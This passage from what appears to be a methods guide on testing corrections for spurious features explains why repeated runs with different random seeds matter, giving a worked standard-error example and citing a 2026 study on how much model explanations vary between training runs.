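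**6. Repeated runs.** Training the uncorrected, corrected and placebo versions several times each, with different random seeds, helps separate a real gain from chance. Suppose the correction gains two points and accuracy has a standard deviation of 1.5 points across runs. With one run of each version, the standard error of the difference is $1.5\sqrt{2} \approx 2.1$ points, so the gain could easily be chance. With five runs of each, it is about 0.9 points. A gain that disappears in the average, or is small compared with its standard error, doesn't show that the correction helped.

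Explanations can vary between runs too. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) measures this by comparing each model's explanation with the average explanation from otherwise equivalent models. Agreement was nearly perfect for one set of sentences but differed significantly when the words were shuffled. If the spurious feature disappears from the map in only some runs, a single before-and-after comparison is not good evidence that the correction worked.
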